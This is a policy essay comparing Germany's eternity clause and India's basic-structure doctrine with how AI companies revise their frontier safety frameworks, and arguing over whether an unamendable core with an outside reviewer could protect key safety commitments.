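# Eternity clauses and basic-structure review as models for protecting core AI safety commitments

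## How are AI safety frameworks changed today, and what would an unamendable core add?

An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that bars amendment of named rules or principles, however large the majority in favor. India's constitution has no such clause, but its Supreme Court imposed a similar limit. Under the Court's basic structure doctrine, Parliament may amend the constitution but may not destroy its essential features, and the Court voids amendments that do. Both devices address the problem that the people bound by fundamental rules usually also have the power to change them.

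Since 2023, AI developers have published safety frameworks, in which they promise how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks are weak because each company writes and interprets its own and decides when to revise it. Applying the constitutional remedy to a company would mean adding a small core that no revision may change and an independent reviewer with the power to void any revision that damages it.

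### What a safety framework promises

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, piloted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Most of these policies work by thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" biological threshold when it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat.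 OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, for instance because it could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A promise like this matters most when keeping it is expensive. That is likely when a model crosses a threshold, because such a model is probably one of the company's most valuable. The company can then keep the promise, break it, interpret the threshold so that the model falls just short of it, or revise the framework. Breaking the promise carries some risk of exposure. Anthropic, for example, lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously and commissions an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether it followed its own procedures. But these checks only test conduct against the current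 text, so conduct that would have broken the promise complies once the company has revised the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and replaced this commitment with commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do.

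### Who decides on a revision

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

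The word "consultation" is weaker than it needed to be, since elsewhere in the same policy Anthropic gives the LTBT a real right of approval. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the LTBT must approve the outside experts who review it. Sometimes the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create. Then both the board and the LTBT must approve the report. So the LTBT can block a Risk Report, yet it has only a voice when the board considers a revision that would take that blocking power away. (Its power to elect directors gives it influence by another route, but that is influence over who votes.)

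An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them "where necessary".

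In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second, separate framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, while keeping the older one as the "foundation" of its approach. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, any of several officers, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, may propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It must publish the changes and its justification for them within 30 days of the update.

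Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the least detailed amendment clause. Under it, the company reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become materially inadequate. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the updated version. The company does not name those bodies, set a deadline for publishing changes or give outsiders a role in the update.

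In each of these procedures, the company itself makes the final decision. The procedures differ in how senior the decision-makers are and how soon the public learns of the decision.

Companies put much of this freedom to revise to good use, and an argument for an unamendable core has to account for that. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that it was lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six because rushing lowered their quality. The April 2026 revision strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the LTBT its say over reviewers. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research entered the policy in October 2024, was split in two in March 2025, and changed again in April and July 2026. Anthropic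 concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If it had frozen the 2024 wording, it would now be using a definition that it no longer thinks measures the right thing.

The July 2026 change also shows why a reviewer could not approve technical revisions without examining them. Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing. Its reason is respectable, since the threshold is aimed at runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. Still, the revision determined when a set of heavier duties begins to apply, even though it left the wording of those duties unchanged. In May 2025 the company similarly amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It called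 the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but a reviewer could not establish that from the length of the change or the company's description of it.

Outsiders can also overstate how much a revision loosens a framework. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The revised framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it has rigorously confirmed that release and judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is looser than a flat refusal but much tighter than Fortune's description, and a reviewer would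 have to decide which of the two to compare it with.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and OpenAI's 30-day clause follows that rule. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the EU AI Act. OpenAI has committed to assess its framework at least once every twelve months under both regimes. For the EU code, it has also committed to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it has fallen short. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

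SB 53 and the EU code do not appear to let an authority veto changes to a safety framework. OpenAI's second framework is good, though indirect, evidence of this. OpenAI wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of both, and its update procedure has no step at which a regulator approves or refuses a change. Company officers propose changes, company lawyers oversee the process, the boards observe, and the company publishes its reasons up to a month later. If either regime required official consent, the procedure would have to include it. A regulator may still pursue a company that breaks its duties, but that is different from blocking a revision.

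The legal duties also apply to a document that may not contain the company's most demanding promises. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks" and describes its main policy as voluntary. OpenAI reserves its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could therefore weaken its voluntary policy while its legal framework still met the statute's requirements.

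Outside rules can still keep a subject in a company's safety framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk of models that manipulate people's views, from the categories it tracked and moved it to its usage rules. Its 2026 document for regulators includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four risk categories, probably because the EU code lists it. The subject has only partly returned, since OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. But OpenAI cannot remove the subject from the EU code on its own.

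Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept that voluntary steps need firmer backing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on five principles, including outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He describes Anthropic's own first moves towards them as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic can withdraw these steps at will until they are formalised.

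### Ordinary, entrenched and unamendable rules

An ordinary rule can be changed by its maker through the usual procedure. Britain's Parliament, for example, can repeal a traffic law by a simple majority. An entrenched rule is harder to change. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. An unamendable rule cannot be changed through the amendment procedure at all. The French constitution, for example, bars any amendment to the republican form of government. The French could still adopt a wholly new constitution, so the bar limits only the amending power.

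By this measure, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are ordinary rules. Anthropic requires a board vote to change its framework, which is slightly more demanding than a chief executive's signature, but companies make most large decisions by board vote.

Entrenchment would be a smaller step than an unamendable core. Anthropic could, for instance, change "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" in its clause on changes. The approval requirement would also have to apply to changes to itself. Otherwise, the board could delete it after mere consultation and then pass the contested revision.

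Even a well-drafted approval rule helps only when people inside the company disagree, as when the chief executive wants a revision and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) does not. It offers no protection once everyone inside agrees, and competitive pressure can produce that agreement without any bad faith. Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite by describing a collective action problem: if one careful developer pauses while the rest go on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Sincere directors and trustees could all find that persuasive. An unamendable core would add protection in this case, because even the consent of the whole company would not be enough to change it.

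The strongest objection to an unamendable core is that nobody could release a company from a commitment that turned out to be harmful. If Anthropic is right that pausing alone would leave the world less safe, an unamendable duty to pause would have forced it to take the worse course. The disagreement is over whether to put more trust in the judgment of the people who made the promise before they knew what keeping it would involve, or of the people who know more but now have a great deal to gain from dropping it. A small core can reduce the problem by protecting only a handful of commitments and leaving testing intervals, threshold definitions and lists of safeguards open to ordinary amendment. But as the July 2026 threshold change suggests, a company can make a protected duty meaningless by redefining its trigger, so even a small core could leave the reviewer with a lot of work.

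### Comment, delay and voiding

A reviewer with only the power to comment can publish an opinion on a revision, but the revision takes effect regardless. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its Risk Reports, though not for revisions. The outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks it to publish its commentary within 30 days. Apart from confidential material, the reviewer may publish what it likes, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. Anthropic calls this "an experiment" and wants the judgments to carry weight with the public and its own employees. Extending the arrangement to revisions would take little effort, but under the present timetables the commentary would come after the changes had taken effect. Anthropic may publish a revised policy on the day it takes effect, and OpenAI may publish changes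 to its regulatory framework up to 30 days after they take effect.

A power to delay would fix the timing. The revision would not take effect until a set period had passed or the reviewer had finished, which would give employees, customers, journalists and legislators time to object. The British House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but cannot finally defeat them. In AI, where a lead over rivals may last only months, even a short delay could remove much of the reason for a hasty revision. The delay would have to apply only to revisions that weaken safeguards, since nobody would want a company to wait 60 days before tightening one. A company could also plan around the delay by filing a revision well before it needs it. OpenAI has ruled out delay by its own internal experts by denying its Safety Advisory Group the ability to "filibuster".

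Voiding a revision means declaring that it has no legal effect, so the earlier text still binds. OpenAI's board comes closest to this power today, since it may reverse a decision of the company's leadership. But the board is part of the company, and it may act on any ground it finds sufficient. A reviewer on the constitutional model would be outside the company and could void a revision only for damaging the protected core, not for being unwise.

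Voiding a revision, unlike commenting on it or delaying it, also applies retroactively. If the revision was never valid, the old text bound the company all along, and any model released under the new text was released in breach. Someone would then have to decide whether the company must withdraw the model, add the missing safeguards or merely admit the breach, which is a good reason for the reviewer to rule before a revision takes effect. A constitutional court can rely on the rest of the state to enforce its judgments, but a private reviewer would need a statute, a contract or a clause in the company's charter that obliged the company to comply. Without one, the company could ignore the ruling, and the reviewer could in practice only comment.

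## How does Germany's eternity clause work?

Germany pairs a written list of unamendable principles with a court that enforces it, and the court has more than fifty years of rulings behind it. The list is in the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the constitution that a West German drafting assembly wrote after the war. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times. An amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the states (the Länder) sit. Article 79(3) then makes an amendment "inadmissible" if it affects any of the following:

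- the division of the Federation into Länder
- the participation of the Länder, in principle, in legislation
- "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20"

Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, acknowledges human rights, and binds every branch of the state to the basic rights that follow. Article 20 establishes Germany as a democratic and social federal state, derives all state authority from the people, and binds all three branches to the law.

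The eternity clause leaves much of the constitution open to amendment. It protects the existence of Länder in general but no particular one, and three of them merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952. It protects the basic rights in Articles 2 to 19, including free speech and privacy, only so far as human dignity depends on them. Article 19(2) forbids the state to touch the "essence" of a basic right, but the Federal Constitutional Court has held that this binds only ordinary legislation, not constitutional amendments.

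The reference to Article 20 also leaves unclear whether the eternity clause protects later additions to that article. In 1968, parliament added a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. Most German commentators think the clause does not protect this addition, since otherwise any two-thirds majority could add to the unamendable core and bind its successors. An AI developer that defined its core commitments by citing sections of its own safety framework would face the same question as soon as it added a paragraph to one of them.

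### What the Weimar experience explains

The usual account, which has a lot of truth in it, is that Hitler used the amendment procedure of the 1919 Weimar constitution to destroy it, and that the drafters of 1949 closed that route. In March 1933, the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The Weimar constitution allowed amendment by a two-thirds majority, and the leading commentators saw no limit on what such a majority could do. Parliament had also got used to passing laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its text, as long as they had a two-thirds majority. Article 79(1) ends that practice by requiring every amendment to change the wording expressly.

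But the Nazis combined the legal procedure with intimidation to pass the Act. They had arrested or driven out all 81 Communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats, and armed stormtroopers stood in the hall. The 444 votes in favor would have been just over two-thirds even of the full house of 647, so a supermajority rule gave no protection once enough deputies were frightened or willing. A month earlier, the government had suspended the main civil liberties by emergency decree. That decree required no amendment, so an eternity clause would not have affected it, and one seems unlikely to have stopped the Enabling Act.

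The idea predates the Basic Law. In 1928 the jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued that the amending power could not reach a constitution's fundamental decisions. The Basic Law added a written rule and a court with the power to apply it. The clause can deny legal cover to a government that wants to abolish democracy while appearing to act legally, but it can do much less against one that no longer cares about appearances.

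### The wiretapping judgment of 1970

The clause's first major test was a Cold War amendment on surveillance. France, the United States and Britain had kept their occupation-era powers over German post and telephone surveillance after the occupation ended in 1955, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Klass and Others v. Germany* recounts. To take over these powers, parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of communications, in 1968. If surveillance serves to protect the state or its democratic order, the amendment allows a statute to exempt the authorities from informing the person concerned and to replace access to the courts with review by a body that the legislature appoints. The state of Hesse and a group of judges and lawyers challenged the amendment, arguing that secret surveillance without judicial review violated human dignity, the rule of law and the separation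 of powers.

In its 1970 wiretapping judgment, the Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority read Article 79(3) narrowly because they saw it as an exception to parliament's general power to amend. They held that parliament may not abandon a protected principle, but may modify even an elementary principle for good reason and within the logic of the system.

The majority then read limits into the amendment that its text does not contain. It required the authorities to inform the person afterwards, once they could do so without endangering the purpose of the surveillance, and it required the substitute review to be as effective as a court's. The majority then measured the implementing statute against the amendment as interpreted. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the statute was held void to the extent that it ruled out notification even where notification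 would do no harm. The ruling had the force of law, so officials had to apply the statute as the Constitutional Court had narrowed it.

Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) dissented and would have voided the amendment. Courts often choose the reading of an ambiguous law that fits the constitution, but the dissenters thought this method was out of place when judging whether part of the constitution was itself valid. They argued that a court should first establish what the amendment means from its wording, context and purpose, and only then compare it with Article 79(3). In their view, the wording plainly allowed permanent secrecy, so it could not be read to require the state to eventually notify people. According to the newspaper Jungle World, they were the first judges to use a new right to publish a dissent.

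The dissenters' method seems better for a company's safety framework. Suppose a developer revised its framework to allow the release of a dangerous model "where circumstances require". A reviewer following the majority would uphold the revision but interpret it to mean that circumstances can never require release without adequate safeguards. Employees and customers would then need to know the ruling to understand the promise, because the text would appear to mean something else. The majority's approach is easier for a company to accept, though, which matters a great deal if the reviewer depends on the company's cooperation.

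### Microphones in private homes

In 1998, a cross-party majority amended Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, to let the police bug homes in criminal investigations. The amendment allows this only if there are concrete grounds to suspect a particularly serious crime, the suspect is presumably in the home, and other methods are close to hopeless. Three judges must approve the order except in urgent cases, and it must have a time limit. DW's *German Eavesdropping Law Unconstitutional* (2004) named three liberal politicians among those who challenged the law, although their party had been in the government that passed it.

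The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) again upheld the amendment. The Court reasoned that dignity requires a core of private life where people can express feelings and intimate thoughts without fear of the state listening. It refused to balance this core against the needs of law enforcement, however serious the crime. The judges observed that some crime will always be grave enough to make a suspect's dignity look less important, and Article 79(3) bars the state from making that comparison.

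The Court upheld the amendment even though it does not mention this absolute core, holding that parliament need not repeat, in every amendment, constitutional rules that apply anyway. Read together with the guarantee of dignity, Article 13(3) authorises only surveillance laws that stay out of the core. The Court declared several provisions of the Code of Criminal Procedure incompatible with the Basic Law because the Code did not do enough to keep the police out. Police must not listen when a suspect is alone or with close confidants, unless there are specific signs that the conversation will concern crimes. If they record protected material by accident, they must stop, delete the recording and not use it.

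Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented. They thought the amendment itself breached Article 79(3) and, like the dissenters of 1970, objected to upholding it by adding limits that parliament had left out. They also feared that each intrusion would make the next look normal. A US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* reports that parliament had until June 30, 2005 to change the law, and that the justice ministry said almost 90 percent of existing home surveillance cases concerned very serious crimes and would still be allowed.

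The judgment also shows a drawback of making a core absolute. Because nothing can outweigh the core, the Court had to define it narrowly, and it excluded conversations that refer directly to specific crimes. Had it counted everything said at home as part of the core, no bugging of homes would have been lawful. Likewise, if a company could never release a model that fell within the protected core, a reviewer of its safety framework would be tempted to find that few models did.

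### Lisbon: a narrow clause with a wide reach

The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 enlarged the powers of the European Union. Members of parliament and other citizens challenged Germany's approval of it, along with a constitutional amendment and a statute that adapted German law to the treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009) rejected the challenge to the amendment in a few paragraphs, because the judges could not see how it affected the protected principles. The Court found that the statute gave the two chambers too little say over later changes to the treaties, and it barred Germany from completing ratification until parliament had fixed this. Parliament passed a new law that September. All eight judges agreed on the result and seven on the reasoning.

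The judgment is better known for its interpretation of Article 79(3). The Court held that no organ of the state may dispose of the constitution's identity, because the German people, as the constituent power, gave none of them that authority. It concluded that the Basic Law guarantees Germany's sovereign statehood, and that joining a European federal state would need a direct decision of the people. The Court also said it would review European legal acts for conformity with the protected identity. Schönberger (2009) observed that the Court's argument rests essentially on its interpretation of Article 79(3).

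The eternity clause does not mention sovereignty, treaties or the European Union. The Court has been cautious about using it against constitutional amendments but rather bold about using it elsewhere. Writing down the core in advance did not stop the judges from drawing large conclusions from it.

### Has the Court ever voided an amendment?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down a constitutional amendment under the eternity clause. In 1996 it upheld severe restrictions on the right of asylum and added that parliament could abolish that right. In January 2024 it upheld an amendment that lets the state withdraw public funding from parties hostile to the democratic order. In the cases where its review had the most effect, the court struck down parts of the ordinary laws passed under an amendment.

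The record appears to have held through 2025 and 2026. The most contested recent amendment, passed in March 2025, allowed a 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects outside the normal debt limits. The outgoing Bundestag passed it after an election but before the new members took their seats. The suit that Fischer-Lescano (2025) filed for four Left party members, *Organstreitverfahren*, concerned the rights of members of parliament in the legislative process. The Federal Constitutional Court (2025) refused to halt the vote and left the question of those rights for the main proceedings.

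Germany may never have passed an amendment bad enough for the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on unamendability, Garlicki and Roznai report the legal scholar Ali Acar's finding that courts in countries without serious democratic problems have never invalidated an amendment on its substance. They also raise a possibility that is harder to rule out from the German record, that a series of small changes can wear away the democratic order without any one of them breaching the core. The Court compares each amendment with the protected principles when someone challenges it, but has no regular occasion to assess the combined effect of many amendments.

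The German technique also depends on the reviewer's power to strike down the rules that implement an amendment. In 1970 and 2004 the Court could uphold the amendments because it could void the statutes that implemented them. A reviewer with power over a company's framework but not over its internal procedures, risk assessments or release decisions could only void a revision to the framework or let it pass, and most reviewers would probably let it pass.

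### Can parliament repeal the clause itself?

Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects. On a literal reading, parliament could repeal it with two-thirds majorities and then abolish the federal states or restrict human dignity by ordinary amendment. The argument for allowing this is that the clause is an exception, and the Court reads exceptions narrowly.

Most German scholars reject the view that parliament could repeal the eternity clause and then amend the principles it protects, and they have the better argument. The clause would not limit parliament if parliament could repeal it at will. Repeal would also "affect" the listed principles by removing their protection. The Lisbon reasoning supports the same conclusion, because if no organ of the state ever received the authority to dispose of these principles, parliament cannot give itself that authority by repealing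 the clause. Parliament has never tried to do so, and the Court has therefore never had to decide the question.

A drafter could avoid the dispute by listing the clause among the provisions it protects. The drafter should also protect the body that reviews amendments. Until December 2024, the Basic Law left the number of constitutional judges and their terms of office to ordinary statute. Parliament then wrote these rules into the constitution to make them harder to change, but a two-thirds majority can still alter them. The principle of the rule of law would probably stop parliament from abolishing judicial review, but it is much less clear that it would stop a majority from adding enough friendly judges to make review ineffective.

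### The exit in Article 146

Article 146 provides that the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day "a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect". In 1949 this reflected the hope that Germany would reunify and its people would then write a permanent constitution. When reunification came in 1990, East Germany instead joined the Federal Republic under the Basic Law, and parliament kept Article 146 in a revised form.

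Article 146 does not specify who would draft a new constitution, whether the people must vote on it directly or what majority would be enough. It is also unclear whether the new constitution would have to respect the principles in Article 79(3). The judges in the Lisbon case mentioned the view that dignity, freedom and equality are universal and so bind even a people making a new constitution, but they expressly left the question open. If that view is wrong, the eternity clause protects those principles only for as long as the Basic Law lasts.

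Limiting the eternity clause to amendments is defensible, because a government that wanted to replace the whole constitution would have to ask the public openly. A company can replace its safety policy much more easily, by withdrawing the old one and publishing a new one on the same afternoon. Protection for its core commitments would therefore have to cover replacement as well as revision.

### What the list does before anyone sues

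Article 79(3) has probably had most of its effect on people drafting amendments, though this is difficult to measure. The 1968 amendment on wiretapping is a single permissive sentence. The 1998 amendment on bugging homes is unusually detailed for a constitution, requiring approval by three judges, a time limit, use only as a last resort, and annual reports to parliament. Its drafters knew that three of the Court's judges had voted to void the 1968 amendment, and in 2004 the Court relied on the new safeguards when it upheld the 1998 amendment. Political bargaining could also explain the safeguards, since the government needed opposition votes and had to make concessions to get them.

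The party-funding amendment is clearer evidence. In January 2017 the Court refused to ban a small neo-Nazi party because it was too weak to achieve its aims, and remarked that parliament could introduce milder sanctions by amending the constitution. Within six months parliament had done so, using a standard very close to the Court's own wording, and the Court upheld the amendment in 2024. The drafters could do this because the Court had explained in earlier judgments what the abstract principles required. A new reviewer of AI safety frameworks would have no such body of rulings at first, so a company's lawyers would have to guess. The reviewer could reduce the guesswork by giving opinions on drafts, as the Court in effect did in 2017.

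## How did India's Supreme Court find a core the text does not name?

Article 368 of India's 1950 constitution sets out how Parliament may amend it and, unlike Germany's Article 79(3), exempts no provision from amendment. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members voting in each house, and those votes must also be a majority of the house's total membership. Changes to certain federal provisions also need the consent of half the state legislatures. The Supreme Court nevertheless voids amendments that damage the constitution's "basic structure", a position it reached over 22 years and four major cases, all of which grew out of disputes over land.

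### Is an amendment a "law"?

The original constitution listed property among the fundamental rights in its Part III, alongside equality, free speech and freedom of religion. State governments wanted to break up large estates, and landlords used these rights to fight them in court. Parliament responded in 1951 with the First Amendment, which shielded land reform from such suits and created the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that courts could not void for breaching fundamental rights.

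The landlords then challenged the amendment itself. Article 13(2) forbids the state to make any "law" that takes away or abridges the rights in Part III, and they argued that an amendment is a law. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Shankari Prasad* (1951). It held that Article 13 covers ordinary legislation, whereas Parliament amends the constitution through constituent power, the authority to make a constitution.

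Parliament went on adding statutes to the Ninth Schedule, including 44 in a single amendment in 1964. The Supreme Court of India upheld that amendment in *Sajjan Singh* (1965), but two of the five judges had doubts. Justice Hidayatullah found it hard to believe that the constitution's assurances of rights were "the play-things of a special majority". Justice Mudholkar asked, without deciding, whether changing a basic feature of the constitution merely amended it or in effect rewrote part of it.

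Two years later, in *Golaknath*, the Supreme Court of India reversed itself by six votes to five. It held that an amendment was a law, so Parliament could no longer use one to abridge any fundamental right. Land reform across the country depended on the earlier amendments, so the majority left those in force and applied the new rule only to future ones.

*Golaknath* protected a core that the text does name, namely the whole of Part III. That core was easy to identify and much too large. It made the property clauses as permanent as the ban on religious discrimination, and a government elected to redistribute wealth was never likely to accept that. Indira Gandhi's party won more than two-thirds of the lower house in 1971, and Parliament then passed three amendments:

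- The Twenty-fourth allowed Parliament to "amend by way of addition, variation or repeal any provision" of the constitution, and exempted amendments from Article 13.
- The Twenty-fifth replaced the "compensation" due for expropriated property with an "amount". It also added Article 31C, which protected certain redistributive laws from claims based on equality, property and the freedoms in Article 19. If a law declared that it had a redistributive purpose, no court could ask whether it really served that purpose.
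- The Twenty-ninth put two land reform acts from the state of Kerala into the Ninth Schedule.

### Thirteen judges and the word "amendment"

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was already challenging the state's land reforms, and he extended his suit to all three amendments. Thirteen judges, the largest bench in the Court's history, heard 68 days of argument and delivered eleven opinions.

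The government claimed that Parliament could abolish free speech and even set up one-party rule, so long as it did not repeal the constitution as a whole. This concession considerably weakened its case, because if amending a constitution does not include replacing it, the meaning of "amendment" has a limit, and the dispute is only about where that limit falls.

Justices Shelat and Grover looked for the limit in the text. Some provisions outside Article 368 let Parliament "amend by way of addition, variation or repeal", while Article 368 originally used only the word "amendment". The assembly that drafted the constitution had rejected a member's proposal to use the longer phrase in Article 368. The judges also noted that the states had to approve a change in how India elects its president, but not the abolition of the office. They thought the drafters could hardly have intended this, and concluded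 that the drafters never imagined Parliament would use the article to abolish such things. The drafting history is weaker evidence than the judges took it to be, since the assembly may have rejected the longer phrase as unnecessary.

The official report of *His Holiness Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalavaru v. State of Kerala* (1973) records how the judges divided on the two main questions. "Implied limits" here means limits that a judge infers from the preamble and the general scheme of the constitution.

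| Judges | Do implied limits restrict the amending power? | May Parliament alter the basic structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Sikri, Shelat, Grover, Hegde, Mukherjea | Yes | No |
| Jaganmohan Reddy | Left open | No |
| Khanna | No | No |
| Ray, Palekar, Mathew, Beg, Dwivedi, Chandrachud | No | Yes |

Seven judges held that Parliament may not change the constitution's identity by altering its basic structure. A different majority of seven held that Parliament's power to amend has no implied limits and that Parliament may amend or repeal fundamental rights. Justice Hans Raj Khanna was the only judge in both majorities, so his opinion is in practice the law of the case.

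Khanna based his position on the ordinary meaning of "amend". To amend something is to change it while it survives, and a constitution that has lost its identity has not survived. The Deccan Herald's *Will the basic structure continue to hold strong* quotes a later judge, R. F. Nariman, making the same point: "there must be something left from the old after the change". Khanna could therefore reject natural rights and unwritten principles as limits on Parliament and still vote against unlimited amendment. He also thought the right to property lay outside the basic structure, and Parliament removed it from the fundamental rights in 1978.

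Parliament won almost every point it had fought over since 1951, but the court rejected its claim to unlimited power to amend the Constitution. All thirteen judges upheld the amendment that protected the Kerala statutes, so Kesavananda gained little. They also upheld the Twenty-fourth Amendment, and ten of them overruled *Golaknath* on the meaning of "law". But seven voided the clause in Article 31C that stopped courts from checking whether a law served its declared purpose.

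### What belongs to the structure?

Chief Justice Sikri named five features: the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. He thought they all rested on the dignity and freedom of the individual. Shelat and Grover added the country's sovereignty and unity and the mandate to build a welfare state, and said that such features "cannot be catalogued but can only be illustrated". Hegde and Mukherjea's examples included sovereignty, democracy, unity and individual freedom, but not federalism. Khanna instead gave examples of what Parliament could not do, such as turn the democracy into a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy, abolish its own two houses, or end the state's neutrality between religions.

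All of them protected democracy, but they agreed only partly on the rest. Neither Sikri nor Shelat and Grover listed judicial review separately, although the Court has since defended it more often than any other feature.

The judges inferred these features from the whole document. Sikri counted secularism as a basic feature in 1973, when the preamble described India only as a "sovereign democratic republic". Parliament added the word "secular" three years later. If Parliament now deleted the word, the principle would remain protected. An implied core in a safety framework would similarly stop a company from escaping a commitment by deleting the sentence that stated it most clearly.

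### The Emergency and the first tests

In June 1975, a High Court voided Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament for breaches of electoral law. Within two weeks her government declared a state of emergency, and went on to jail opponents and censor the press. In August Parliament passed the Thirty-ninth Amendment, which declared her election valid and barred courts from hearing disputes about a prime minister's election.

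In *Indira Gandhi v. Raj Narain*, decided that November, the Court voided this part of the amendment, using the doctrine for the first time since *Kesavananda*. Four of the five judges had dissented in 1973 but now treated that ruling as binding. The judges' reasons varied, with Khanna relying on free and fair elections as a condition of democracy and Justice Y. V. Chandrachud on equality before the law. Khanna also explained that he had never meant to exclude every fundamental right from the basic structure, which mattered because he had cast the deciding vote in *Kesavananda*.

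Gandhi still kept her seat, because Parliament had also retroactively rewritten the election statutes she had broken, and the Court upheld those changes. Three of the judges held that the basic-structure doctrine applies to constitutional amendments but not to ordinary statutes.

Days later, Chief Justice Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider *Kesavananda*, then dissolved the bench after two days of argument. The lawyer Nani Palkhivala defended the ruling, and Khanna, who sat on the bench, later wrote that Palkhivala's eloquence had "seldom been equalled".

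### The amendment that tried to end review

Parliament used the Forty-second Amendment of 1976 to overrule the doctrine. A new clause (5) in Article 368 declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend, and a new clause (4) barred courts from questioning any amendment. The amendment also widened Article 31C to protect any law that pursued any of the directive principles, the social and economic goals in Part IV of the constitution that courts cannot enforce directly.

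The owners of a nationalised textile mill challenged these changes. In the Supreme Court of India's *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980), all five judges struck down both new clauses. Chandrachud, who had dissented in *Kesavananda*, wrote the leading opinion as chief justice. He argued that the constitution gave Parliament only a limited power to amend, and that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited. The limit was therefore part of the basic structure. He wrote that rights without remedies are "as writ in water". Clause (4) was struck down along with clause (5) because Parliament could do anything it liked if no court could review its amendments, and ordinary statutes passed under such an amendment would escape review too.

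The argument holds if the amending power was limited to begin with, which Parliament denied. It therefore depends on *Kesavananda*, or on a theory such as that in Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), which treats the amending power as one that the people delegate. But it does settle for India whether parliament could repeal the limit itself, a question Germany's drafters left open.

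The Court also voided the widened Article 31C by four votes to one, with Justice Bhagwati dissenting on this point. Legislators can claim that almost any statute serves some social goal, so the majority thought the change would suspend equality and the basic freedoms for most legislation.

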